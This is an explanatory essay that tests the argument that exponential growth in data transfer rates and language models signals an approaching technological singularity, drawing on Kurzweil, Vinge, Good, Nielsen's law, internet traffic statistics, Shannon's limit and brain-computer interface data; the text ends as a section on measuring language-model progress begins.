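# Growth in data transfer rates and language models as evidence of an approaching technological tipping point

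## The argument and the mathematics behind it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event after which technological change outruns human control or prediction. Futurists who expect it usually cite measured trends. One is the decades-long rise in the data transfer rate, the number of bits a link carries per second (also called "bandwidth" in computing). Another is the progress of large language models, neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Some futurists take these trends as a sign that technology is near a tipping point, a threshold after which change sustains or accelerates itself. Critics answer that even a steep rise does not show that a tipping point is near.

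Written out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Data transfer rates grow exponentially, that is, by a constant percentage per unit of time.
2. Language models improve exponentially.
3. Growth of this kind will continue.
4. Therefore a break in history is near.

No author appears to have made the whole argument from both data transfer and language models, so this section attributes each step separately. The premises about data transfer and continued growth come from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that growth in communications had been "even more explosive than in computation". The singularity entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a reference wiki, likewise lists "Internet speed" beside gene sequencing and computer chips as a clear case of exponential change. The premise about language models is closest to the position of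 Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who runs the company SingularityNET. In March 2024, Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* reported his view that AI research was entering a period of exponential growth.

Writers who mention bandwidth and AI together mostly do so loosely. Carroll, in *Today's AI is tomorrow's dial-up!*, compares people who are still "playing around" with prompts to people waiting on a modem while the rest of the world has fibre, but measures neither trend. The essay *Singularity* presents the telephone, radio, the internet and language models as milestones in a single acceleration. The most serious link comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who was writing long before language models of the present kind existed. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) suggested that large computer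 networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence, and that every improvement in people's ability to find and communicate information already adds something to natural intelligence.

Different evidence bears on each step of the argument. Historical figures for link speed (the rate at which a link can carry data) and traffic (the amount of data actually sent over a period) test premise 1. Benchmark scores and other measures of model capability test premise 2. If faster links helped to produce better models, it would be a mistake to count the two trends as fully independent evidence. Past forecasts and signs of levelling off test premise 3. Attempts to calculate a date from a curve, evidence that AI speeds up its own development, and economic statistics bear on the conclusion.

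The conclusion does not follow from the premises, so it needs evidence of its own. Someone could accept all three premises and still expect the next decade to repeat the last one at a larger scale, with the same percentage growth every year. To predict a tipping point, the argument must also claim either that growth will speed up or that some particular level of technology will have effects that lower levels did not, and Kurzweil claims both.

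### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a claim about evolutionary processes, and he counts technology as one. Engineers use the tools of one stage to build the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, which increases the growth rate itself. His evidence was a plot of speed per $1,000 for 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

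He also gave a small model. Let *V* be computing power per unit of cost and *W* the stock of knowledge about building computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to power:

V = c₁W  and  dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds spending on computation, *N*, which itself grows exponentially, and makes knowledge accumulate in proportion to N × V. Now the growth rate of *W* is c₁c₂N, and it rises exponentially along with spending. He calls the result "double" exponential growth. (The simplified closed formula in his essay is weaker than his equations: its exponent works out as proportional to t², so its growth rate rises only in a straight line.)

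The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century data is a true double exponential. Its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth, was about 4.1 years in 1900 and a little over 14 months in 2000. If the formula held until 2100, the doubling time would be about 4 months. The doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so even this curve stays finite at every date. The model's acceleration comes entirely from the spending term, and spending on computers cannot outgrow the economy forever.

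The law's treatment of limits matters most for premise 3. Kurzweil accepts that any one method eventually reaches its limit. In his account, Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, was an S-shaped curve that would end by 2019. Chips were the fifth method to advance computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He argues that when one method nears its limit, a new one takes over, and the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential. He saw the same pattern in communications, where fibre optics and optical switching brought advances that did not depend on smaller transistors.

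This answers the simple objection that every technology reaches its limits, since Kurzweil's claim is about the succession of technologies and still holds when any one of them ends. But the claim rests on a successor having appeared the previous four times in computing. Nothing in the model above ensures that another will arrive on schedule, and its equations have no term for limits.

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. His two best-known dates are 2029 for human-level AI, which Live Science traces to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and 2045 for the singularity.

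### Goertzel's forecast and Novella's objection

Goertzel updated the argument to include language models. At a conference in Panama City on 1 March 2024, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as humans across many fields, could plausibly arrive within three to eight years. He thought 2029 or 2030 most likely and 2027 possible. Live Science reported three lines of evidence: Kurzweil's models, how much language models had improved within a few years, and Goertzel's own project, OpenCog Hyperon, which joins several kinds of AI system into one architecture.

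Goertzel does not think language models will become AGI by themselves. He expects AGI to come by another route, with language models as one possible component, and he treats their progress as a sign of how fast the field is moving. He also acknowledged that he "could be wrong" and that AGI might require a quantum computer with a million qubits.

The neurologist Steven Novella objected within the week in *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (Novella, 2024). Without disputing that AI was advancing quickly, he argued that exponential growth in one area at one time does not establish a general rule about technology. Someone who believed in such a rule would have predicted a hydrogen economy twenty years earlier, and airliners have become no faster in fifty years. He said forecasters have to examine each technology separately, and even then they learn only about a limited stretch of the future. As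 a non-expert, he guessed that AGI was 20 to 30 years away.

The airliners are a good counterexample to Kurzweil's broad statement that the law "applies to all of technology". They are weaker evidence against the narrower version, that the law shows up most precisely in information technologies, which include data links and language models. Novella's practical advice to look at each curve still applies. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the AI researcher Carlini thinks the exponential curve for language models may continue for years, or may stop within a year or two because data, computing power or funding runs short, or because the underlying design has a hard limit.

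### Three meanings of "singularity"

The evidence needed also depends on what "singularity" means. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, distinguished three schools of thought that people often conflate.

Kurzweil sees the singularity as steady acceleration. He argues that technological change follows smooth curves, so one can predict with some precision when it will cross a given threshold. He wrote in 2001 that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth looks like a rupture only to people with present-day minds.

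Vinge describes the singularity as a limit on prediction, "a point where our models must be discarded". The creation of greater-than-human intelligence would cause it. Predicting exactly what such an intelligence would do would require being equally intelligent, just as predicting the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue requires playing at its level. Vinge based his timing largely on the steady improvement of hardware and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also said that evidence against his forecast would be hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s, which he expected to happen if machine intelligence proved out of reach, because engineers would fail to automate increasingly complex design work.

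The third meaning is the intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people in all intellectual activities could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

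The three ideas support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong ones. Extending today's trend line to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge, who thinks nobody can predict that far ahead. It also contradicts Good, because an intelligence explosion would bend the line upwards.

A tipping point is a threshold, and Kurzweil's smooth acceleration has none. Vinge's horizon is a limit on what people can know. In principle it could arrive while every measured growth rate stayed the same, though Vinge himself expected progress to become much faster. The intelligence explosion is the closest to a tipping point, and Yudkowsky calls the enhancement of intelligence "a classic tipping point", but the explosion is only one possible course of events after the threshold. A technology could also pass a threshold, speed up for some years and level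 off well short of anything Good had in mind.

In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity". The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that he also described AI as advancing along an exponential curve, with no single moment identifiable as the tipping point. These statements are compatible in Kurzweil's sense of the word, but they would be hard to reconcile if the singularity were itself a threshold.

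### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Three kinds of curve recur in these debates. They can look alike over a short stretch, and they imply very different futures.

**Exponential growth** follows the formula

x(t) = x₀(1 + g)^t

where x₀ is the starting value and *g* the growth per unit of time. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), and it never changes. At 50% a year it is 0.693 / 0.405 = 1.71 years, or about 20.5 months. Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, gives some everyday comparisons. A bank account at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy at 3% in about 23. Felten, a computer scientist, adds that exponential growth is very common and does not by itself make a quantity special. What is unusual about computers is the size of the percentage.

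**Hyperbolic growth** follows

x(t) = k / (t_s − t)

where t_s is a fixed future date. As *t* approaches that date the denominator goes to zero and *x* goes to infinity. Every doubling uses up half of the time that remains. Suppose the first doubling takes one year, the next six months, the next three. The intervals 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months add up to 24, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years and the formula has no value after that. The table sets this curve beside an exponential that starts at the same value and also takes a year over its first doubling.

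| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 1.875 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | infinite |

After one year, an observer with only the two endpoints could not tell the curves apart. The exponential, however, never reaches infinity. A quantity that starts at one and grows by 50% a year is still a finite number with 177 digits after a thousand years. For this reason, Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* rejects exponentials and uses a hyperbola to extrapolate AI progress. The drawback is that a rising hyperbola always yields a date regardless of the data.

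**Logistic growth** follows

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t_m)))

where *K* is the ceiling, t_m the moment at which the curve reaches half of it, and *r* the growth rate at the very start. The growth rate at any later moment is r(1 − x/K). If growth starts at 50% a year, it is still running at about 44% when the quantity has reached a tenth of its ceiling, and in noisy data that difference is easy to miss. At half the ceiling it has dropped to about 22%. Doubling times lengthen from the beginning, long before the curve looks flat.

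### Why an exponential has no knee

An exponential on an ordinary chart usually looks like a long flat stretch, a bend, and then a steep climb. Kurzweil uses this picture in *Reinventing humanity*, where he describes growth that starts out almost unnoticeably and turns explosive "beyond the knee of the curve".

The bend, or knee, in the curve is an artifact of the chart. At an annual growth rate *g*, moving *s* years along an exponential curve multiplies every value by (1 + g)^s, so a later stretch has exactly the same shape as an earlier one, with different numbers on the vertical axis. At 50% growth a year, the curve crosses half of its final height 20.5 months before the right-hand edge, whether the chart ends in 2006 or 2026. The climb that looks steep on the 2006 chart looks flat on the 2026 one. *singularity is near* (amitp, 2005) quotes a comment by the investor Steve Jurvetson that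 if the data are plotted again five years later, the apparent knee will have moved five years. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the curve is a straight line with no knee.

The writer Kevin Kelly turned this into a general objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that anyone living through exponential growth, at any date, will see the curve rise like a wall just ahead, so its appearance is not evidence for any particular date. His examples included a chart of major historical events, with logarithmic scales on both axes, that the journalist Kevin Drum had extended to the present.

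Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, rejected that extension as invalid because a straight line supports extrapolation only when the time axis is linear. He seems to be right about this. He conceded Kelly's main point, that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", and named bandwidth among the quantities to which this applies. But he argued that absolute levels matter. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand people cared. When the network later grew from 10 million to 80 million, the curve had the same shape, but the effect on the world was far greater.

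Kurzweil's example is sound as a claim about consequences, but it does not justify the inference from the curve, because the curve does not show which level is transformative. Identifying that level requires other evidence, such as an account of what people can do with 80 million connected computers that they could not do with 80,000. Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, allows a knee of sorts on an S-curve. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* places it roughly where growth slows and the curve starts to fall away from the exponential it resembled, with only about a tenfold increase still to come.

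A tipping point, in the sense of change that begins to speed itself up, must shorten the doubling time. Ordinary exponential growth already contains feedback, since each year's increase is proportional to the current level, and a constant doubling time means that this feedback is as strong as before. Goertzel's forecast is consistent with this, because he expects AGI to produce an intelligence explosion and with it a higher exponential growth rate.

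Growth rates have increased in the past. Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment on the post that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run. Population growth, for instance, rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano did not expect growth rates to rise forever. He thought the open question was whether they could still reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would be willing to call a singularity.

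A shorter doubling time is evidence of a tipping point but not proof, because a burst of spending or a switch from an exhausted technology to a new one can also shorten it for a few years. But if the doubling time doesn't shorten, there is no sign of a tipping point, however large the numbers become. A link speed that grows by 50% a year for forty years ends up about 11 million times higher, but its doubling time stays at 20.5 months. If growth then rose to 100% a year and stayed there, the doubling time would fall to 12 months. Three years at that rate would multiply the speed by only 8, compared with 3.4 on the old trend, but would be better evidence of a tipping point than the 11-million-fold rise before it.

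## How fast data transfer has grown

Writers on the growth of data transfer may have any of four quantities in mind, and these grow at quite different speeds.

Jakob Nielsen, a web usability specialist, proposed in 1998 that the highest connection speed a household can buy grows by 50% a year. CircleID's *Nielsen's Law of Internet Bandwidth*, by the telecoms consultant Doug Dawson, reports that Nielsen updated his figures in 2008 and 2019 and that the rate had held for 36 years.

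The average speed of a household internet connection in the United States rose from 104 megabits (million bits) per second in 2020 to 214 in 2024, according to figures in Telecompetitor, a telecoms news site.

Internet links between countries had a total installed capacity of 2,259 terabits (trillion bits) per second in mid-2026, up 23% in a year, according to Brodsky (2026) in *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*. Installed capacity is the number of bits per second the links could carry if they were all fully used. Brodsky works for TeleGeography, a research firm that has tracked long-distance networks since 1999.

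The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, estimates traffic, the amount of data actually sent, each year. ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster, but fixed networks still carry most* puts fixed broadband traffic at 7.3 zettabytes in 2025 and mobile at 1.5 zettabytes. A zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes, and a byte is eight bits.

| Series | What the figure covers | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
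|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest home connection | High-end users (Nielsen's law) | 1984–2019 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Average connection | US households | 2020–2024 | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Installed capacity | Internet links between countries | 2022–2026 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Traffic, fixed | World | 2021–2025 | 16% | 4.7 years |
| Traffic, mobile | World | 2021–2025 | 19% | 4.0 years |

The table's rows cover different periods, which makes the contrast look somewhat larger than it is. Nielsen's 50% figure covers decades that include the dial-up era, while the other rows cover only the 2020s.

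Top speed and traffic can drift far apart because most links stand nearly idle. Ulm, Maricevic and Ranganathan (2022), in *Broadband Capacity Growth Models*, give the formula that cable companies use to plan a shared line:

C ≥ N × T_avg + K × T_max

Here *C* is the capacity the line needs, *N* the number of homes on it, T_avg the average use per home at the busiest time of day, T_max the fastest speed on sale, and *K* a safety factor of about 1. In their example, 150 homes use 3 megabits per second each, the top plan is 1,000 megabits per second, and K = 1.05. The homes' combined use accounts for 450 of the 1,500 megabits per second of capacity. The other 1,050 let one household briefly reach its advertised speed. An operator can therefore double the advertised speed, and the capacity reserved for it, without anybody sending more data.

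### Nielsen's law and Edholm's law

Nielsen measured the speed of his own connections, starting with a 300-bit-per-second telephone modem in 1984. By 1998 he had found growth of 53% a year, which he rounded to 50%, and over the next ten years he measured 49%. His law describes a "high-end user" who pays extra but buys tested equipment from an ordinary shop, so it excludes laboratory records. At 50% a year, speed rises about 57-fold in a decade. Nielsen compared this with Moore's law, which he took as 60% a year, or a hundredfold in a decade, and concluded that the connection would remain the bottleneck for people using the web.

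He expected average speeds to rise more slowly still. Telephone and cable companies have to dig up streets and equip hundreds of thousands of local exchanges, so they invest cautiously. Customers gain less from a faster line than from a faster computer, because how quickly web pages load also depends on the rest of the network. As the internet spreads, new users tend to choose cheaper connections, which lowers the average.

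The law is easy to test because it gives a specific speed for each year. Starting from 300 bits per second in 1984, growth of 50% a year gives 300 × 1.5ⁿ bits per second after *n* years. That is 38 megabits per second in 2013 and 7.5 gigabits (billion bits) per second in 2026.

In 2013 Nielsen upgraded to 58 megabits, 50% more than the formula gives. Google Fiber, an American provider, was already selling 1 gigabit in a few places, about 26 times the formula's figure. Ten years later the company introduced an 8-gigabit home service at $150 a month, slightly faster than the formula gives for 2026. CircleID reports that Nokia has made 25-gigabit modems available for home connections. The formula's figure for 2026 is therefore close to the speed of a premium service that some households can order, and well below that of the fastest equipment.

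This is a good record for a forecast from 1998, but the test is loose. *Is Nielsen Ready to Retire?* (Ulm, Cloonan and colleagues, 2014) dates the 300-bit modem to 1982, and starting two years earlier multiplies every later value by 2.25. The formula then gives 16.8 gigabits for 2026, and Google Fiber's 8 gigabits is less than half of that. The timing of upgrades also matters, because speeds at the top of the market grow in jumps and the rate is steady only over a long period. Nielsen thought his 58 megabits slightly disappointing because he had already had 31 in 2010, which meant growth of only 23% a year. Google Fiber sold gigabit connections for most of a decade before it added a 2-gigabit service in 2020, then reached 8 gigabits within three years.

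The growth rate is open to some dispute. *Keeping Pace with Nielsen's Law* (Knittle, 2016), a paper for CableLabs, the cable industry's research consortium, suggests that the speed of the fastest plans on sale may have grown by closer to 60% a year. Growth of 60% a year from 300 bits per second in 1984 gives 1 gigabit per second in 2016, which fits the gigabit plans of that time. But the same rate gives 112 gigabits per second in 2026, more than four times the speed of Nokia's modems. If Knittle was right about the years before 2016, growth has slowed since, and if Nielsen was right, it has held steady, but in neither case has the doubling time become shorter.

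The law also applies only to downloads. Ulm, Cloonan and colleagues put growth in upload speeds at around 30% a year, though the industry had not tracked them for long. They added that the speed of the fastest plan is a commercial decision, so cable companies could stop raising it if competition allowed.

Edholm's law covers other kinds of link. IEEE Spectrum's *Edholm's Law of Bandwidth* (2004) credits it to Phil Edholm, then chief technology officer of the equipment maker Nortel. He sorted links into wireless ones that work on the move, such as mobile phones; "nomadic" ones that work in many places but not while travelling, such as Wi-Fi; and fixed cables, such as an office network. On a logarithmic axis, the data transfer rates of all three rise along roughly parallel straight lines, and the slower kinds trail the faster ones by a predictable number of years. Applications spread in the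 same order, from faster links to slower ones. Streaming music became practical on home desktops around 1998 and on laptops in coffee shops by 2003, and Edholm's lines implied it would be practical on mobile phones by about 2008.

The lines also gave rates for about 2009: 1 megabit per second on third-generation mobile phones, 10 megabits over Wi-Fi and 1 gigabit on office desktops. The mobile figure turned out about right, but the Wi-Fi figure was probably too low and the desktop figure too high.

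Later accounts often state Edholm's law as a doubling every 18 months. In the article, that claim comes from Hossein Eslambolchi, then president of AT&T Labs, but his own example doesn't fit it. He started from a home modem of 1,200 bits per second in 1980 and expected speeds to grow a thousandfold in 21 years, passing 1 megabit per second by 2001, which they did. Doubling every 18 months would have multiplied speeds by 16,384 over those 21 years. A thousandfold increase takes only about ten doublings, or one every 25 months. Edholm's figures for office networks, which went from 10 to 100 megabits per second in five years, do fit a doubling every 18 months.

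### The world's capacity to communicate

Top speeds are a poor measure of how much information people exchange. In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, Hilbert and López (2011) tried to measure that amount worldwide between 1986 and 2007, across 60 analogue and digital technologies from newspapers to graphics chips.

For each technology in each year, Hilbert and López multiplied the number of devices or subscriptions by the performance of each one, then added up the results. The hard part was putting telephone calls, printed pages and video files on one scale. They converted everything into "optimally compressed" bits, roughly the fewest bits that would hold the same content, so better compression software counts as a gain even when the cable stays the same. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*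 (Hilbert and López, 2012) explains that the estimates draw on more than 1,100 sources and that other researchers could reasonably have made different choices.

Hilbert and López measured storage and computing by what the installed machines could do, but telecommunication by the bits people actually sent in a year. Their telecommunication series is therefore closer to traffic, despite the word "capacity" in the title.

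It grew by 28% a year over the two decades. General-purpose computing grew by 58%, information storage by 23% and broadcasting by 6%. Compounded over 21 years, telecommunication rose about 180-fold and general-purpose computing about 15,000-fold. Hilbert and López also give doubling times per person: 34 months for telecommunication, 18 months for general-purpose computers, and 14 months for "application-specific" computing, meaning chips that do one job inside another device. (These per-person figures are almost exactly what the growth of the world totals implies. Allowing for population growth would lengthen the one for telecommunication by about two months.)

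Several things probably explain the gap between 34 months and 14 to 18. The computing total includes the full power of idle computers, but the telecommunication total includes only actual use, which is limited by the hours people have for talking or watching. Telecommunication also started from a large base, since telephone networks were already busy in 1986. Nielsen's point about streets applies here too, since a household can replace its computer in an afternoon but not the cable outside. Meanwhile, graphics chips spread very quickly, and general-purpose machines' share of the world's computing power fell from 41% in 1986 to 3% in 2007.

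The follow-up study *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by more, and how much by better technology?* finds that better technology contributed two to six times as much to growth as additional devices did. Subscriptions were levelling off at two or three per person. Once everybody has a telephone and an internet connection, growth has to come from each connection carrying more.

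At least for the world as a whole, these figures contradict Kurzweil's remark that growth in communications had been more explosive than in computing. He wrote in 2001, at the end of a decade in which internet traffic did grow faster than computing. But the internet had started from almost nothing and was only one part of telecommunication.

### Growth since the 1990s

Internet traffic has the longest yearly record of the four series. Cisco (2015), the network-equipment maker, published monthly traffic figures for 1984 to 2014. In 1984, the entire internet carried 15 gigabytes a month, as much as the average user alone accounted for in 2014. The growth rates below come from Cisco's figures up to 2014 and from the ITU's after that.

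| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1990 | 101% | 12 months |
| 1990–1995 | 173% | 8 months |
| 1995–2000 | 247% | 7 months |
| 2000–2005 | 89% | 13 months |
| 2005–2010 | 50% | 20 months |
| 2010–2014 | 33% | 30 months |
| 2021–2025, fixed | 16% | 56 months |
| 2021–2025, mobile | 19% | 48 months |

Cisco and the ITU define traffic differently, so their growth rates are safer to compare than their totals. The doubling time has lengthened in every period since 2000, and by 2025 it was several times as long as in the 1990s.

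The first three rows are just as relevant to the tipping-point argument. In Cisco's figures, the doubling time shrank from 12 months to 7, as it would under hyperbolic but not exponential growth. Anyone extending that pattern in 2000 would have expected even faster growth, but the doubling time nearly doubled over the next five years. The web had opened the internet to the general public, and the burst of growth ended as the public came online.

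The acceleration in the late 1990s may be partly due to poor data. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, noted in 2001 that nobody had published reliable traffic figures since 1995, when the US government's NSFNET backbone shut down. It estimated that traffic had doubled every 12 to 18 months in the later 1990s, which is growth of 59% to 100% a year. That is slower than Cisco's figures and far slower than the popular claim of a doubling every 90 days. CAIDA's estimate removes most of the speed-up, but today's growth of 16% to 19% a year is still well below the rate it gives for the later 1990s.

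Cisco pointed out that percentage growth normally falls for something that began near zero. The amount of traffic is still growing. Fixed traffic rose by 1.1 zettabytes between 2024 and 2025, about twice a full year's internet traffic in Cisco's 2014 figures. But Cisco did not expect growth to fall below 20% in the foreseeable future, and by the ITU's count it has.

Growth in installed capacity has slowed less. TeleGeography reported growth of 29% for 2021. Brodsky (2025), in *Total International Bandwidth Now Sits at 1,835 Tbps*, gave 23% for the latest year and an average of 24% over four years. For 2026, both figures are 23%. Brodsky describes the pace as having "leveled out". At 23% a year, capacity doubles every 3.3 years. It grew by 424 terabits per second between 2025 and 2026.

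The total excludes links inside AI data centres and the private networks that large content companies run outside the public internet. Brodsky says these private networks are growing more quickly. AI has so far had little effect on the public network. Operators told TeleGeography that it had not caused a surge in traffic. Brodsky cites a study by the network-analytics company AppLogic, which found that AI traffic on fixed networks grew by about 90% in 2025 but remained negligible compared with video and social media.

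Average speeds in the United States grew by 22% to 24% a year between 2020 and 2023, then by 9% in 2024. These rates are calculated from the speeds Telecompetitor reports, though the percentages it prints are higher. One slow year is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, particularly after many households had moved to much faster plans. ICLE, a US research centre for law and economics, found that the share of households with at least 1 gigabit per second rose from about 3% in 2019 to 33% in 2023.

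### Whether Nielsen's law is failing

Some analysts believe the slowdown will soon reach the top of the market too. Telecompetitor's *Bandwidth Demand Forecast* describes a report by the research firm Strategy Analytics on whether Nielsen's law is nearing its end. The report forecasts that growth in download demand will fall from 34% a year in 2018 to 6% in 2030, and that 300 megabits per second will be enough for most households until 2031. Its reasons are mostly about video. Streaming services adjust picture quality to the available connection, better compression offsets higher resolution, and 8K video will probably remain niche. Console games need quick responses more than high speeds, and most smart-home devices send very little data.

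These are good reasons to expect traffic growth to slow, and the ITU's figures are consistent with them. But they don't show that Nielsen's law has failed, because the law concerns the fastest plan on sale. The report acknowledges that the law had been accurate since 1983. A provider may sell an 8-gigabit plan to people who use less than 1% of its capacity. Still, operators who see traffic flattening have less reason to pay for the next upgrade, so slower traffic growth may eventually hold back top speeds.

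The industry disagrees even about whether traffic growth is slowing. TV Technology's *Growth of Fixed Broadband Traffic Will Slow* notes that Phil McKinney, the head of CableLabs, had repeatedly said he saw no slowdown. Using data from tens of millions of modems, Ulm, Maricevic and Ranganathan found that average use per subscriber doubled every two years in the 2010s. Growth then began to slow, before the pandemic pushed use up again. They fitted exponentials and a straight line to the data from 2016 or later, and several S-curves to data going back to 2010. On one S-curve, use would level off at about 25 megabits per second per home, enough for two and a half ultra-high-definition video streams. Virtual reality might start a new S-curve on top of the old one. The uncertainty in their projections roughly doubles every five years.

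The engineer William Webb predicted in a 2016 book that demand for mobile data would plateau by 2027. *The End of Telecoms History*, a newsletter from the network software company Rakuten Symphony, says that actual use has followed his forecast closely. Slides from a 2025 talk at TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, argue that it would take an extra 10 to 15 gigabytes per person per month to make a material difference to networks, and that no foreseeable application is likely to add that much. That would be a large increase, since the average mobile subscription used 15.3 gigabytes a month in 2025, according to the ITU. But mobile traffic grew by an average of 19% a year from 2021 to 2025, so growth would have to stop abruptly for demand to plateau by 2027.

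Light Reading's *Broadband access networks on path to 1-terabit speeds by 2040* reports the opposite forecast, from the cable engineer John Chapman. He says access speeds rise a thousandfold every 20 years and will reach 1 terabit per second by 2040. Even this optimistic rule means growth of 41% a year, or a doubling every two years, which is slower than Nielsen's law.

### Shannon's limit and optical fibre

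Demand may flatten before physics gets in the way, but there is a physical limit as well. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out the highest rate at which a channel with random noise can carry data with as few errors as one likes:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

*C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* the width of the frequency band in hertz, *S* the signal power and *N* the noise power. Capacity rises in proportion to the width of the band, but only with the logarithm of signal quality.

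An old telephone line with a band of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second, since log₂(1,001) is about 10. Doubling the band doubles the rate to 60,000, while doubling the signal power raises it by only 10%, to about 33,000. Reaching 60,000 through power alone would require a signal about a million times as strong as the noise. Good engineering can bring a link close to Shannon's limit, but further large gains require more frequency band or more channels side by side. Mobile operators add both by buying radio spectrum and building more, smaller cells that reuse the same frequencies.

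An ordinary long-distance optical fibre has one core, the thin central strand that carries the light. Commercial systems send many colours of light through it at once, each with its own data. Intense light slightly changes the optical properties of the glass, which makes the signals distort one another, so increasing the power beyond a certain point reduces the core's usable capacity.

Researchers have exceeded the usual limits of such a core by using a wider band of optical spectrum. In 2024 an international team led by Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) sent 402 terabits per second through 50 kilometres of commercially available fibre, then a record for that type. The team used 37.6 terahertz of spectrum, several times as much as ordinary commercial systems use, and needed new amplifiers for the additional wavelengths. The rate was about 11 bits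 per second per hertz, so most of the gain came from the wider band.

Researchers have also multiplied the paths inside the fibre. In 2023 NICT reported 22.9 petabits (thousand trillion bits) per second through one experimental fibre with 38 cores, each carrying light in three separate patterns. The 114 paths averaged about 200 terabits per second each. At the full 22.9 petabits, one fibre could carry ten times the international internet capacity that TeleGeography counted in 2026, though only over a short distance. In 2025 NICT and Sumitomo Electric sent about 1 petabit per second over 1,808 kilometres, through a 19-core fibre no thicker than a standard one.

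Shannon's formula therefore sets no fixed ceiling on network capacity, because operators can always lay more cores or more fibres. But when each path is near its limit, doubling capacity means paying for about twice as many paths, with amplifiers and receivers for all of them. Kurzweil would call parallel cores the next method taking over from an exhausted one. Whether they can sustain exponential growth depends on their cost per bit falling year after year, which a laboratory record does not show.

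### Extrapolating from two points

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) attacked extrapolation in general, using the example of another kind of data link, the brain-computer interface, which turns brain activity into commands or text. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer this way, and four years later they could send 40, or five letters. At this rate of progress, the argument went, such links would be as fast as speech by 2020.

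"This rate of progress" could mean linear or exponential growth. A straight line through the two points rises by 9.5 bits a minute every year and reaches 173 bits a minute by 2020, which is about 22 letters or four words. An exponential through the same points grows by 111% a year, doubling every 11 months and multiplying by 20 every four years. It reaches 1.4 million bits a minute by 2020, or about 36,000 words.

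People speak at roughly 150 words a minute. At five letters to a word and Nordmann's eight bits to a letter, that is 6,000 bits a minute. The exponential reaches this rate in 2012 and the straight line in about 2633, so neither gives 2020. To reach it in 2020, growth would have had to drop from 111% to 43% a year straight after the second measurement, and two measurements are not enough to justify choosing that figure over any other.

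Nordmann objected that the projection ignored how hard users had to concentrate to send each bit, which made the method far more tedious than talking. He thought overcoming this limit would take much better knowledge of how particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain.

Data transfer rates have risen since then, but later than projected. In 2021 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University reported that a paralysed man with electrodes implanted in his brain could write 90 characters a minute by imagining the movements of handwriting. By Nordmann's measure that is 720 bits a minute, four times the straight line's value for that year and a tiny fraction of the exponential's. Two years later, Willett's group decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute, and a group led by Edward Chang at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78. Both systems got about one word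 in four wrong.

Seventy-eight words a minute, about half the speed of speech, is roughly 3,100 bits a minute. The rate in 2006 was 40 bits a minute, so it grew by 29% a year and doubled every 2.7 years, about three times as long as the doubling time between Nordmann's two points. The comparison is rough, because the later systems used software that corrects errors using the statistics of English, and because the researchers had changed the task. Volunteers tried to write or speak instead of labouring over individual bits, and the computer decoded the brain signals that go with those familiar movements. This removed much of the obstacle that Nordmann had identified.

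## How fast language models have improved

A language model's ability has no natural unit like the bits per second used for data links, so researchers must choose what to count before they can measure how fast models are improving. Arguments about acceleration mostly rely on two measures. The time horizon, from the nonprofit METR, is the length of task that a model can complete. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a single score per model computed from many tests.

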